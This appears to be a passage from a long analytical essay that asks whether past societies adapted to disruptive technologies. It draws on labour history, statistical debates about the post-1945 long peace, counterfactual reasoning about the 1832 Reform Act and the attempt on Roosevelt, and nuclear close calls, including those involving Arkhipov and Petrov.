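The hand-loom weavers seem closest to people whose work AI replaces. They had a marketable skill, and machines in their own country came to do the same work more cheaply. Early automation had raised their pay before later automation destroyed it, as also happens in Kulveit and colleagues' model of AI and wages. Enslaved cotton workers are a poor match because the cotton gin increased the demand for their labour. The Plains nations lost mainly land and food, but settlers also had little use for their work, which is one way they resemble the people in the most pessimistic AI scenarios.

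The telephone operators are a better guide if AI replaces a few occupations at a time and employers keep finding new uses for people. The weavers' children also benefited from new work. Whether that will happen with AI depends partly on how easily it can substitute for workers. In a simplified version of Allen's model, without land,

profits/wages = *c* × (*K*/*E*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here *K* is capital, *E* is the number of workers multiplied by how productive technology makes them, *c* is a constant, and σ measures how easily capital replaces labour. If wages start at 60% of income and investment doubles *K*/*E*, labour's share rises to 75% when σ is 0.5, meaning machines are poor substitutes for workers, and falls to about 51% when σ is 2. Allen finds that σ was below 1 in industrial Britain, which is why investment eventually ended the pause. If AI can do most of what workers do, σ could be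 well above 1, and investment would then keep reducing labour's share.

People today have advantages that the weavers lacked, including unemployment insurance and the vote. The vote did not help the telephone operators much, but they were a small group and few other voters shared their problem. If AI displaced workers in many occupations at once, those workers would have more trouble finding other jobs, but they could more easily form a majority of voters.

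## Does the long peace since 1945 show that states adapted to modern weapons?

Unlike the power loom and the dial telephone, which hurt particular groups of workers, modern weapons can destroy whole states. Yet the great powers have not gone to war with one another since 1945, and optimists often cite this as proof that governments can learn to live with a dangerous technology. The peace could also be luck, and statisticians have argued for over a decade about how to tell the difference.

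### From Gaddis to Pinker

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period since 1945 the "long peace" in a 1986 article. International Policy Digest quotes his claim that the Cold War had produced the century's "longest period of stability in relations among the great powers". E-International Relations quotes a passage in which he asks whether "peace" is a stretch for decades full of limited wars, revolutions and ethnic violence. Even the narrower claim about great powers holds only if China was not yet one, because American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953.

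Gaddis attributed much of this stability to the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued more broadly in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of nearly every kind has declined over the centuries as states grew stronger, trade spread and people came to sympathise with strangers. Pinker measures war by deaths per head of population, which, as National Geographic explains, allows comparisons between societies of different sizes across thousands of years.

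The argument from past adaptation needs something closer to Pinker's explanation of the peace, because better institutions and attitudes might also help with the next dangerous technology. A balance between two superpowers could be an accident of the Cold War. But a few peaceful decades are weak evidence for either explanation, since the great powers of Europe also avoided war with one another from 1871 until 1914.

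### Why wars differ so much in size

Most of this debate still relies on two patterns that the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the history of war.

One is that the sizes of wars follow a power law. The probability of a war that kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is a constant that sets how quickly large wars become rare. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, estimates α at 1.53 for wars between states that killed at least 7,061 soldiers. The chance that such a war kills at least *x* is then

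(*x*/7,061)^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in death toll makes wars about 3.4 times rarer (10^0.53). For every 34 wars that kill at least 10,000 people, about ten of them kill at least 100,000 and three kill at least a million. A war that has passed 7,061 deaths has about a 1.6% chance of reaching the size of the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million soldiers.

Most familiar quantities, such as height, don't follow a power law. Clauset imagines a United States in which heights do, with the same average as now. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order would meet long runs of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were shrinking.

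The average size of past wars is also a poor guide. Wars ten times as large are 3.4 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as many total deaths as the step below. The largest war so far therefore dominates the average, and a larger one would raise it sharply. In a pure power law, the average is infinite whenever α is below 2.

In Richardson's other pattern, new wars begin at a constant rate, so the chance that one starts next year does not depend on how long ago the last one started. Since 1823 a new war between states has begun every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years.

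Together, these patterns can produce long quiet periods without any change in how states behave. Clauset estimates that, if nothing has changed since 1823, a war as large as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years. At that rate, there is a 60% chance of going 80 years without one.

### Clauset's test on 95 wars

Clauset asked how surprising the long peace would be if Richardson's patterns had held throughout. Clauset used the Correlates of War list, which has 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter.

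| Wars beginning in | Large wars | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset simulated many histories by keeping the year each war began and drawing its size at random from the sizes of the 95 real wars. These histories have no underlying trend in war size, yet 62% of them contain a period at least as long as 1940–2003 with no more than five large wars. About 11% contain a period as violent as 1914–1939.

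Clauset's simulations of future wars suggest that if large wars continue at the rate of 1940–2003, it will take about a hundred years from 2003 before the long peace can be clearly distinguished from chance. If there are no large wars at all, it will take only a few decades less. In an interview, Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly estimated that it would take another 70 to 75 years without wars on the scale of the two world wars.

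The 62% figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was, because it counts a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. At the whole record's average rate of one large war every 7.5 years, the 64 years from 1940 to 2003 would have had 8.5 large wars on average, and the probability of five or fewer would have been about 15%. Neither figure is low enough to rule out chance. The 15% figure is better for someone who had a reason to expect a change in the 1940s before looking at the data, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, and the 62% figure is better for someone who noticed the quiet first and then looked for an explanation.

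The table also shows that large wars were much rarer after 1940 than between 1914 and 1939, but only slightly rarer than in the century before 1914. The decline can look like states learning to control modern weapons if the comparison starts in 1914, but if it starts in 1823, the decline looks more like a return to normal after a terrible quarter-century. Returning to the nineteenth-century rate could still count as an achievement, since there were many more states and their weapons were far deadlier.

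### Wars larger than any so far

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the first century, each with more than 3,000 dead. They argue that the average death toll of past wars understates how deadly war is, because the largest wars are so rare that a short record usually contains none of them.

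An infinite average makes no sense for wars, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If *H* is the world's population, *L* is the smallest war included and *Y* is the number killed, they replace *Y* with

*L* − *H* ln((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*))

This hardly changes the death tolls of the wars in the record. With a population of 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million becomes about 73.4 million. But a toll of half of humanity goes from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and a toll of everyone becomes infinite. They can then fit the stretched numbers with a power law that has no upper limit, and convert the result back.

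They also scaled each war's death toll up to the world's population in 2015. Among wars that killed at least 145,000 people on this scale, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and their corrected average is 36.9 million. With a lower cut-off of 50,000, the corrected average is nearly three times the recorded one. The corrected averages depend on the same power law holding for wars larger than any in history, which nobody can check.

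Cirillo and Taleb also looked at the gaps between very large wars. Without the scaling, wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from this average by more than a century. They conclude that sixty years without such a war is far too short to show that they have become less likely, and that the data support neither a change nor the absence of one. Cirillo later put this more strongly in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, writing that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically". That goes too far, because a peaceful decade is always a little more likely if the danger has fallen, and so is weak evidence that it has.

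In a chapter they wrote together for Taleb (2020), *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, they acknowledge that they did not correct for survivorship bias. They consider the bias negligible before 1960, because no war was likely to affect all of humanity, but they think the risk of such a war has been considerably higher since. The years that optimists cite as evidence of adaptation are therefore the ones in which a disaster could have left nobody to compile the record.

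### Evidence of a change around 1950

Other researchers have found signs of a real change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, studied the same 95 wars as Clauset but modelled the sizes of all of them, while Clauset had counted only the large ones. They looked for a year when the pattern of war sizes changed, and found that 1950 was the most likely.

The date is uncertain. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reports that an earlier version of their analysis pointed to 1965, and Cunen cautioned at the time that the result was not "bomb-proof". The founding of the United Nations or the first nuclear weapons would explain a peace that began in 1950 much better than one that began in 1965.

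Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of changes in the sizes of wars. They used an algorithm that splits a list of wars into successive periods wherever this makes the sizes easier to describe, with a penalty for each extra split. Without the penalty, it would find a change after almost every war. When they first tested the algorithm on simulated data containing no change, one way of setting the penalty produced many false changes and another usually produced none, so they put most trust in changes found both ways.

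In the real data, they found changes just before the First World War and just after the Second, and possible ones around the 1830s and 1994. The exact years depend on which list of wars they use and whether they adjust for population. They found no change in wars between groups that are not states, so the method does not find changes everywhere. Their results fit the idea that 1910–1950 was exceptionally violent at least as well as the idea that states became unusually peaceful afterwards.

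Clauset's results are more compatible with these than they seem. Wars of ordinary size are common enough for researchers to detect a fairly small change, while Clauset's test depends on 24 large ones. States could have become better at keeping ordinary wars small without reducing the chance of another world war, and the claim that they adapted to modern weapons depends mostly on whether they reduced that chance.

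Fagan and colleagues also describe a simpler test by Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel, who compared wars, including civil wars, before and after a chosen year and rejected "no change" for some definitions of a large war. The choice of year made a great difference. Their list has 574 wars from 1816 to 2007, and 362 of them, or 63%, began by 1945. Of the eight that killed the largest share of the world's population, six began by 1945. If the dates were random, six or more would fall in that period about 38% of the time. The other two, the last phase of the Chinese civil war and the Korean War, began by 1950, so moving the dividing line five years later puts all eight in the earlier period, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

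There may be good reasons to prefer 1950, since the institutions of the post-war world took a few years to build. But putting the dividing line just after the last very large war partly determines the result. Hirschman's study of Chilean inflation had the reverse problem, because it stopped just before the hyperinflation.

### Deaths or deaths per person

Spagat and van Weezel's result also depends on dividing deaths by world population, which makes recent wars look smaller because the population has grown so much. A war that kills a million people kills 80 in every 100,000 in a world of 1.25 billion, roughly the population in 1850, but only about 12 in every 100,000 in a world of 8 billion.

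*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) shows the effect most clearly, using 570 wars between and within states. For each possible turning point, van Weezel estimated the probability that the share of wars above a given size had fallen, then averaged the probabilities across sizes. The average never exceeds 37% when size is measured by number of deaths, but when it is measured by deaths per person, the average exceeds 66% for every turning point from 1940 onwards and peaks at 1947.

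Clauset objects that dividing by world population implies that doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Cirillo and Taleb cite the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be content with a relative decline, since by that logic two million deaths a year might count as progress in a world of nine billion. But deaths per person measure the risk to an average individual, which is why people compare countries' murder rates rather than their numbers of murders.

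Deaths per person seem the better measure of how war affects ordinary people's welfare. But an optimist who claims that governments have learned restraint needs to explain why wars kill as many people as before, and population growth in countries that were not fighting is a poor explanation.

Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight is even more likely to mislead. The Correlates of War list had 23 states in 1820, which makes 253 pairs. Today there are about 195 states, which makes nearly 19,000 pairs. Even if wars broke out as often now as in 1820, the rate per pair would have fallen by almost 99%, though most of those pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, were never likely to fight.

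Another weakness of all these counts is that they mostly include only deaths in battle. Fagan and colleagues point out that the Correlates of War list gives about 111,000 deaths for the later phase of the Taiping rebellion and no figure for the earlier one, although the war killed at least 20 million people. Better figures for such wars would strengthen the case for a decline by raising the nineteenth century's death toll, but counting deaths from famine and disease more fully in recent wars would weaken it.

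### Fewer outbreaks and the danger of escalation

Braumoeller (2019), in *Only the dead*, separates how often fighting starts from how deadly it becomes. His main finding on outbreaks is that, leaving aside the two world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half (passage in Marginal Revolution, *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide*, 2019). The decades that Gaddis called the long peace therefore came at the end of a long rise in the number of conflicts.

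Braumoeller found no such fall in how deadly wars become. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary from Braumoeller's research group, concludes that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s. Braumoeller attributes changes in how often states fight to international orders, which are shared expectations that let countries act together, such as the Concert of Europe after 1815 and the alliance of Western states after 1945. This gives optimists some support, because international orders are institutions and people can build them, but they also break down, as the Concert of Europe did.

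In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) tracked yearly battle deaths in wars between 1946 and 2008. They found that the largest wars usually became large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each further year of fighting carried about a 10% risk that deaths would at least roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more.

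In Clauset and colleagues' data, very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, perhaps because rebels run out of recruits or money. Large wars between states showed no such tendency. Governments can raise taxes, conscript more soldiers and bring in allies. The evidence on wars between states is thin, since the data include only 22 wars fought between states or by states abroad. To reproduce the sizes of wars since 1823, Clauset and colleagues had to assume that these wars start 20 times larger than civil wars and can escalate twice a year. Still, if they are right, institutions that make wars less frequent may do little to limit a war once it starts.

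### The wars of the 2020s

None of these studies includes the war that began when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *UCDP*, a June 2026 announcement from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, reported eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since the programme's records begin in 1946. These included conflicts between Iran and Israel and between India and Pakistan. Counting civil wars, there were 65 conflicts involving at least one state, also a record. About 244,600 people died in organised violence of all kinds. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same programme's data but gives a slightly higher total of more than 255,000.

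The record of eight is less dramatic than it sounds, because Uppsala counts a conflict once it has killed 25 people in a year, while Clauset's data include only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. But the war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 alone, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war.

Even so, the evidence that large wars between states have become rarer is slightly stronger now than in 2003, when Clauset's data ended. Extending the record to 2025 adds 22 years and, on a rough count, one large war, which makes six since 1940. At the average rate since 1823, there would have been between ten and eleven. If that rate had not changed, the chance of seeing six or fewer would be about 10%. For the record up to 2003, the equivalent chance was 15%.

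This count leaves out the war in Sudan, where massacres of civilians in the city of El Fasher helped raise deaths from one-sided violence from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025. It also doesn't account for how much larger the war in Ukraine could become. Clauset and colleagues suggest that Western governments may have prevented a dramatic escalation by increasing military aid slowly.

### What a test can miss, and what could have caused a change

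Clauset's test cannot show that nothing changed. Suppose the true rate of large wars halved in 1940. The expected number over the next 64 years would then fall from 8.5 to about four. The result would be significant at the usual 5% level only if three or fewer wars occurred, so the test would detect the halving just 39% of the time. Clauset accepts that a modest change could have gone unnoticed and rules out only a dramatic one.

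Even a real decline in battle deaths would not prove that states had adapted. Van Weezel mentions that military medicine may have improved, so that soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them. Battle deaths could then fall even if governments fought just as hard as before.

If governments did fight less, many things could explain it. Pinker and others credit trade, and alliances are another popular explanation. But *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examines a study that had linked both to fewer armed disputes, and finds no clear effect on actual wars. Fazal attributes the near end of violent state death since 1945 to a norm against conquest. Such a norm would support the argument from past adaptation, and it bears directly on the survival of states. Yet it took hold just as the United States became dominant and nuclear weapons made conquest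 far more dangerous.

These proposed causes all date from about the same time, so a change point around 1950 cannot show which of them kept the peace. The answer matters for AI. If a norm kept the peace, governments might build a similar one for another technology. If it was mostly fear of nuclear retaliation, governments held back because the weapon itself frightened them, and a technology that makes its users richer at each stage of its development may not frighten them.

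## How close past political transitions came to failing

People who call the peace since 1945 lucky mean that events could easily have gone another way. E. H. Carr dismissed such speculation as a parlour game. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock contrasts Carr with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who saw that every claim about causes contains a counterfactual. Optimists need counterfactuals as much as pessimists do, because the claim that good institutions brought a society through a crisis implies that the same society would have done worse with worse institutions.

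### What makes a counterfactual plausible

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin 2020, first published in 1996) proposes criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. These could be applied, for example, to the claim that there would have been no world war in 1914 if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo.

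The antecedent, the thing one changes, should be clear, and here it is a single turning. It should also require as little rewriting of history as possible. "If Germany had been a democracy" fails this test because it changes decades of German politics, and with them much else that might have affected the war. The story must also fit what we know about how wars start and the known facts, including the awkward fact that other armed conspirators were waiting in the city. Someone who thinks alliances and armaments had made war very likely will expect that another crisis would have set it off. Finally, the claim should have implications historians can test. If war was becoming unavoidable, governments should have been more willing to fight in each successive crisis before 1914, which historians can check in the archives.

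These criteria eliminate bad counterfactuals but do not measure how probable the good ones are. The preference for small changes also favours causes such as assassinations, storms and close votes over slow ones such as population growth, so a historian who considers only small changes may overestimate the role of luck.

### Why known outcomes look likely

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those whose account ended with a sentence saying that the British had won gave it 57%. False endings also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Across six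 versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 11 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important to the students. According to the account, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Butterfield similarly accused Whig historians of letting the outcome determine which facts they treated as important.

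Some increase is reasonable, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. Suppose that the British chance of winning was either 30% or 70%, and that both seem equally likely, which averages 50%. A British victory favours the higher figure and raises the average to

(0.3² + 0.7²)/(0.3 + 0.7) = 58%

The mistake is clearer in Fischhoff's second experiment. He asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

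More than 800 scholarly papers had featured hindsight bias by the time of the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), but replications of Fischhoff's original design have had mixed results. FORRT's list of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, has one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. In one of the failures, also titled *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found only a small effect when they pooled all the comparisons. Hindsight probably makes past successes look more certain than they were, but there is no standard correction for it.

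### Why imagined alternatives look likely too

Thinking in detail about what else could have happened can produce the opposite error. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts how likely Western domination of the world had been at various dates, and how likely the alternatives were. Some of the experts first broke the alternatives down into specific possibilities, such as no region dominating because Europe was weaker or other regions resisted better, or China or the Islamic world dominating instead. This made the alternatives seem more likely, so the probabilities these experts gave added up to more than one.

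In a made-up example, an expert gives Western domination a 60% probability and everything else 40%. Asked about four alternatives separately, the same expert gives them 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%, because each sounds plausible on its own. The alternatives then add up to 65% instead of 40%, which brings the total to 125%.

Tetlock and Lebow found that experts who liked tidy general theories readily dismissed counterfactuals that threatened those theories. More open-minded experts were more prone to the unpacking error, in which imagining alternative outcomes in detail makes them seem more probable than they were. A historian can partly guard against this error by making the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%, and by also listing the different ways the actual outcome could have come about.

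A historian usually has only one case to study. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) considers how organisations can learn from rare events. An organisation can study the few events it has more closely and from more points of view, or it can add to them by examining near misses and imagining other histories. For example, an airline that has never had a crash can learn from planes that almost collided.

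A near miss between two planes can suggest that flying is dangerous, because they came so close, or that it is safe, because they did not collide. It helps to know why they missed. If a warning system told one pilot to climb, the system helped prevent a collision. If the planes happened to be at slightly different heights, the next pair may not be. The same question applies to political crises.

### The British reform crisis

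In 1830 at most 3% of the English population could vote. Liverpool was the only large industrial city outside London with its own members of Parliament, while some boroughs that had shrunk to almost nothing still had two. Landowners effectively chose many of the members.

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which were taking away their winter work. The unrest spread along the roads through much of southern and eastern England. Labourers burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters, many of them signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, use a list of 2,818 of these Swing riots. The labourers were mainly protesting low wages and lack of work, and there is little sign that they were campaigning for the vote. But a revolution had just overthrown the French king, and wealthy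 people in Britain feared that radical politicians would turn the riots into a British revolution.

Aidt and Franck identify five points at which reform could have failed. The first was in November 1830, when Earl Grey formed the first government in more than 25 years that favoured reform. His party, the Whigs, wanted to give seats to the industrial cities and votes to more property owners. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved their reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Grey then called an election, which the Whigs won comfortably.

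In October the House of Lords rejected the bill. Crowds burned Nottingham Castle, and rioters in Bristol set fire to the bishop's palace and the prisons. The government introduced a new version, but in May 1832 the Lords voted to postpone its main clauses. Grey asked King William IV to appoint enough new lords to outvote the opponents, and resigned when the king refused.

During the "Days of May" that followed, reformers held huge meetings, threatened to stop paying taxes and urged people to withdraw their gold from the Bank of England. The Duke of Wellington tried and failed to form a government from the rival party, the Tories. The king recalled Grey and promised to appoint the new lords if necessary. Most of the Tory lords then stayed away, and the bill became law on 7 June.

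### What the riots changed

Aidt and Franck could test only one of the five hurdles statistically, the election of 1831. They compared 244 English constituencies, controlling for earlier voting and local conditions. Each additional riot within ten kilometres was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a rise of about 4.5 points. The Whig share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. On these figures, the estimate explains about a third of the increase, although Aidt and Franck say it explains about half.

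A simple comparison could mislead if riots were more common in places that already leaned towards one party. Aidt and Franck therefore also matched constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none. The matched comparison suggests that the riots raised the overall Whig share by about 11 points.

Their third method uses the walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began. Places further along the roads had fewer riots, so if distance affected the vote only through the riots, it can isolate their effect. This method gives 2.53 points per riot, or about 24 points for the average constituency. As a check, Aidt and Franck found that distance did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of the riots.

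The choice between these estimates decides whether the riots were necessary for the Commons to pass the bill. After the election, the bill passed its second reading there by 367 votes to 231, a majority of 136. England had 489 seats, and each seat that changed hands moved the majority by two. A rough calculation gives the majority without the riots:

| Method | Rise in Whig share due to riots | English seats | Result without the riots |
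|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 4.5 points | 22 | Passes by about 92 |
| Matched constituencies | 11 points | 54 | Passes by about 28 |
| Distance from Sevenoaks | 24 points | 117 | Fails by about 100 |

Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the estimates based on distance are so large because they ignore how the effects of riots varied from place to place. He concludes that the historical evidence does not support the claims that the riots were instrumental in passing reform or that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. Oddly, the largest estimate also implies that without the riots, the Whigs would have won only about a third of English seats in an election about a popular reform, fewer than they won in 1826.

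The bill would therefore probably have passed the Commons in July 1831 even without the Swing riots. This is not certain, because comparing constituencies would not detect fear that spread equally across the country. But Aidt and Franck found no clear effect from riots 50 to 75 kilometres away, which suggests that reading about a riot mattered less than having one nearby.

By contrast, anything that changed a single vote could have reversed the one-vote victory in March. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, Aidt and Franck (2019) find that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part in how members voted that night. Violence in the towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside did not.

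### Self-correction or near revolution?

The historian E. P. Thompson thought Britain was "within an ace of a revolution" in the autumn of 1831 and again in the Days of May. The historian Joseph Hamburger argued that radical leaders exaggerated the danger to frighten the government. There is evidence for both views. The authorities lost control of central Bristol for most of a weekend, but the army stayed loyal and the government had put down the Swing riots with little difficulty. The Whig leaders had also wanted a limited reform long before the riots started.

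Reform may have been self-correction that worked because people feared a revolution. The same seems to have happened elsewhere. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance of reform to about 16%. This supports the optimists' view, since it suggests that rulers can learn from disasters in other countries. But, as with factory safety laws, they may not act without protest.

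The British state adapted well enough in 1832 to survive, but the labourers gained very little. The share of the English population with the vote rose from 2–3% to 4–6%, which left most ordinary people without political power. Most farm labourers could not vote until 1884. The authorities hanged 19 of the Swing rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

### The shots at Roosevelt

On 15 February 1933 Giuseppe Zangara, an unemployed bricklayer, fired five shots at Franklin Roosevelt in a park in Miami. Roosevelt was due to become president in 17 days. A quarter of American workers were unemployed, and banks were failing across the country. Zangara was about five feet tall and stood on a wobbly chair to see over the crowd. A bystander, Lillian Cross, said she had pushed his arm. The shots missed Roosevelt but hit five other people, including Anton Cermak, the mayor of Chicago, who died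 in March.

The gunman would have killed Roosevelt if he had aimed slightly differently, so this counterfactual requires only a small change to what happened. The vice-president-elect, John Nance Garner, would then have become president under a constitutional amendment that the states had ratified three weeks earlier.

It is much harder to say what Garner would have done. Officials from the outgoing administration helped to draft the emergency banking law that Roosevelt signed in March, so Garner would probably have signed something similar. He had also supported public works in 1932. But he was more conservative than Roosevelt and came to oppose much of the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, so Social Security's old-age pensions might have come later or in a weaker form.

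### Several routes to the same reform

The Lords rejected the British reform bill in October 1831, but reform still became law eight months later. Because reform could survive a setback, calculating the chance that every step would go well can make reform seem less likely than it was. If there were five steps, each with an 80% chance of going well, all five would go well only a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

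Even the one-vote victory in March may have mattered less than it seems. Four weeks later the government lost a vote on an amendment by eight, and Grey responded by calling the election. If the bill had failed in March, he might have called it a month earlier, provided the king agreed. In May 1832 the king still wanted a substantial reform, and Wellington was willing to pass a reform bill if he could form a government. Wellington had opposed reform for years, so his bill might have been weaker.

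When people can try again, the chance of overall failure can be much lower than the chance that any one attempt fails. Suppose that a reform has three separate chances, each with a 50% probability of success. It fails only if all three do, which happens 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The chances are rarely separate, however. If there is also a 20% risk of a military crackdown that would end all three, the probability of failure rises to

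0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%

Imagining other routes to reform is a form of unpacking too, and it can make success look more likely than it was. One way to check is to look at what happened in other countries. In July 1830 the French king, Charles X, responded to losing an election by restricting the press and the vote, and lost his throne within days. France went through another revolution in 1848 and a coup in 1851, but by the late 1870s it was a stable republic in which all men could vote, which was not yet true in Britain. Prussia kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Western European countries therefore seem to have been fairly likely to widen the vote by one route or another, though some did so decades later than others and with far more bloodshed.

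This kind of robustness depends on surviving the failures. British reformers lost in October 1831 and could introduce another bill in December, but a nuclear crisis that ended in war might leave nobody able to try again.

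## Nuclear close calls and what survival proves

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), many people at the time feared that a nuclear war would come quickly unless governments banned the weapons or put them under international control. Like the long peace between the great powers, the absence of nuclear war could be due to adaptation or luck. Those who credit luck say that the weapons nearly went off several times. To judge between the two explanations, one has to look at how close these incidents came to causing a war and what prevented it.

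### Submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. The Soviet Union had already sent four submarines carrying nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British institute Chatham House, describes what happened to one of them, B-59.

American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make submarines surface. Washington had warned Moscow about this, but nobody had told the submarine commanders. B-59 could not reach Moscow by radio, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun. He is supposed to have said, "We will die, but we will sink them all." On the other three submarines, the captain and the political officer could launch a nuclear torpedo if they both agreed, but on B-59 a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, also had to agree.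 Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky to wait for orders, perhaps with help from the political officer, and the submarine surfaced.

Savitsky's words come from the recollections of another officer on board, published forty years later. Arkhipov gave a different account in a 1997 talk. He said the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing and shining searchlights, and Savitsky could have mistaken this for an attack.

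The difference matters because of the launch rules. The captain of another submarine recalled that commanders could use the nuclear torpedo if depth charges broke the hull, if they came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow ordered it. The practice charges damaged B-59's antennas but did not break its hull, so an underwater launch would have violated these rules. A launch from the surface might have seemed to follow them.

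It is also hard to know what Savitsky intended. The captain of a fourth submarine, B-130, also ordered his torpedoes readied, but mainly because he feared the political officer would report him for reluctance.

### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches North America's skies for attack, showed many incoming Soviet missiles. Data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

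Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, American warning screens showed two missiles, then more than two hundred. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages that looked like attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty computer chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

The system arguably worked both times, because officers had independent sensors to consult and nobody could have launched a missile in response without an order from the president. But a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could have reached Washington in about ten minutes, so officers had little time to check. They would also have found the same alarm harder to dismiss in October 1962, when an attack was easier to believe.

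### Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 25–26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. The computers showed one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system had misidentified as missile launches.

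Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, quotes Petrov as saying, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night." Weiner thinks another officer would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting the launch as real.

This is probably too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything. A warning would have gone to the general staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and the radars would still have shown no missiles. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm would have led to a launch even if Petrov had reported it as real. But Andropov was seriously ill and feared an American attack, and nobody knows what he would have done with a few minutes to decide.

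### Disputes over how close they were

Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents of "near nuclear use" between 1962 and 2002, including the four described above. Five involved an escalating conflict, such as the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan in 1999. Most of the others began with a misunderstanding or a technical fault. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often against protocol.

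They warn that the list may be far from complete, since governments have good reasons to hide such incidents. The United States and Britain look worse than they should because they disclose more incidents, while little is known about China or North Korea. The list also leaves out accidents with the weapons themselves. In 1961, for example, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, which Weiner says probably should have detonated.

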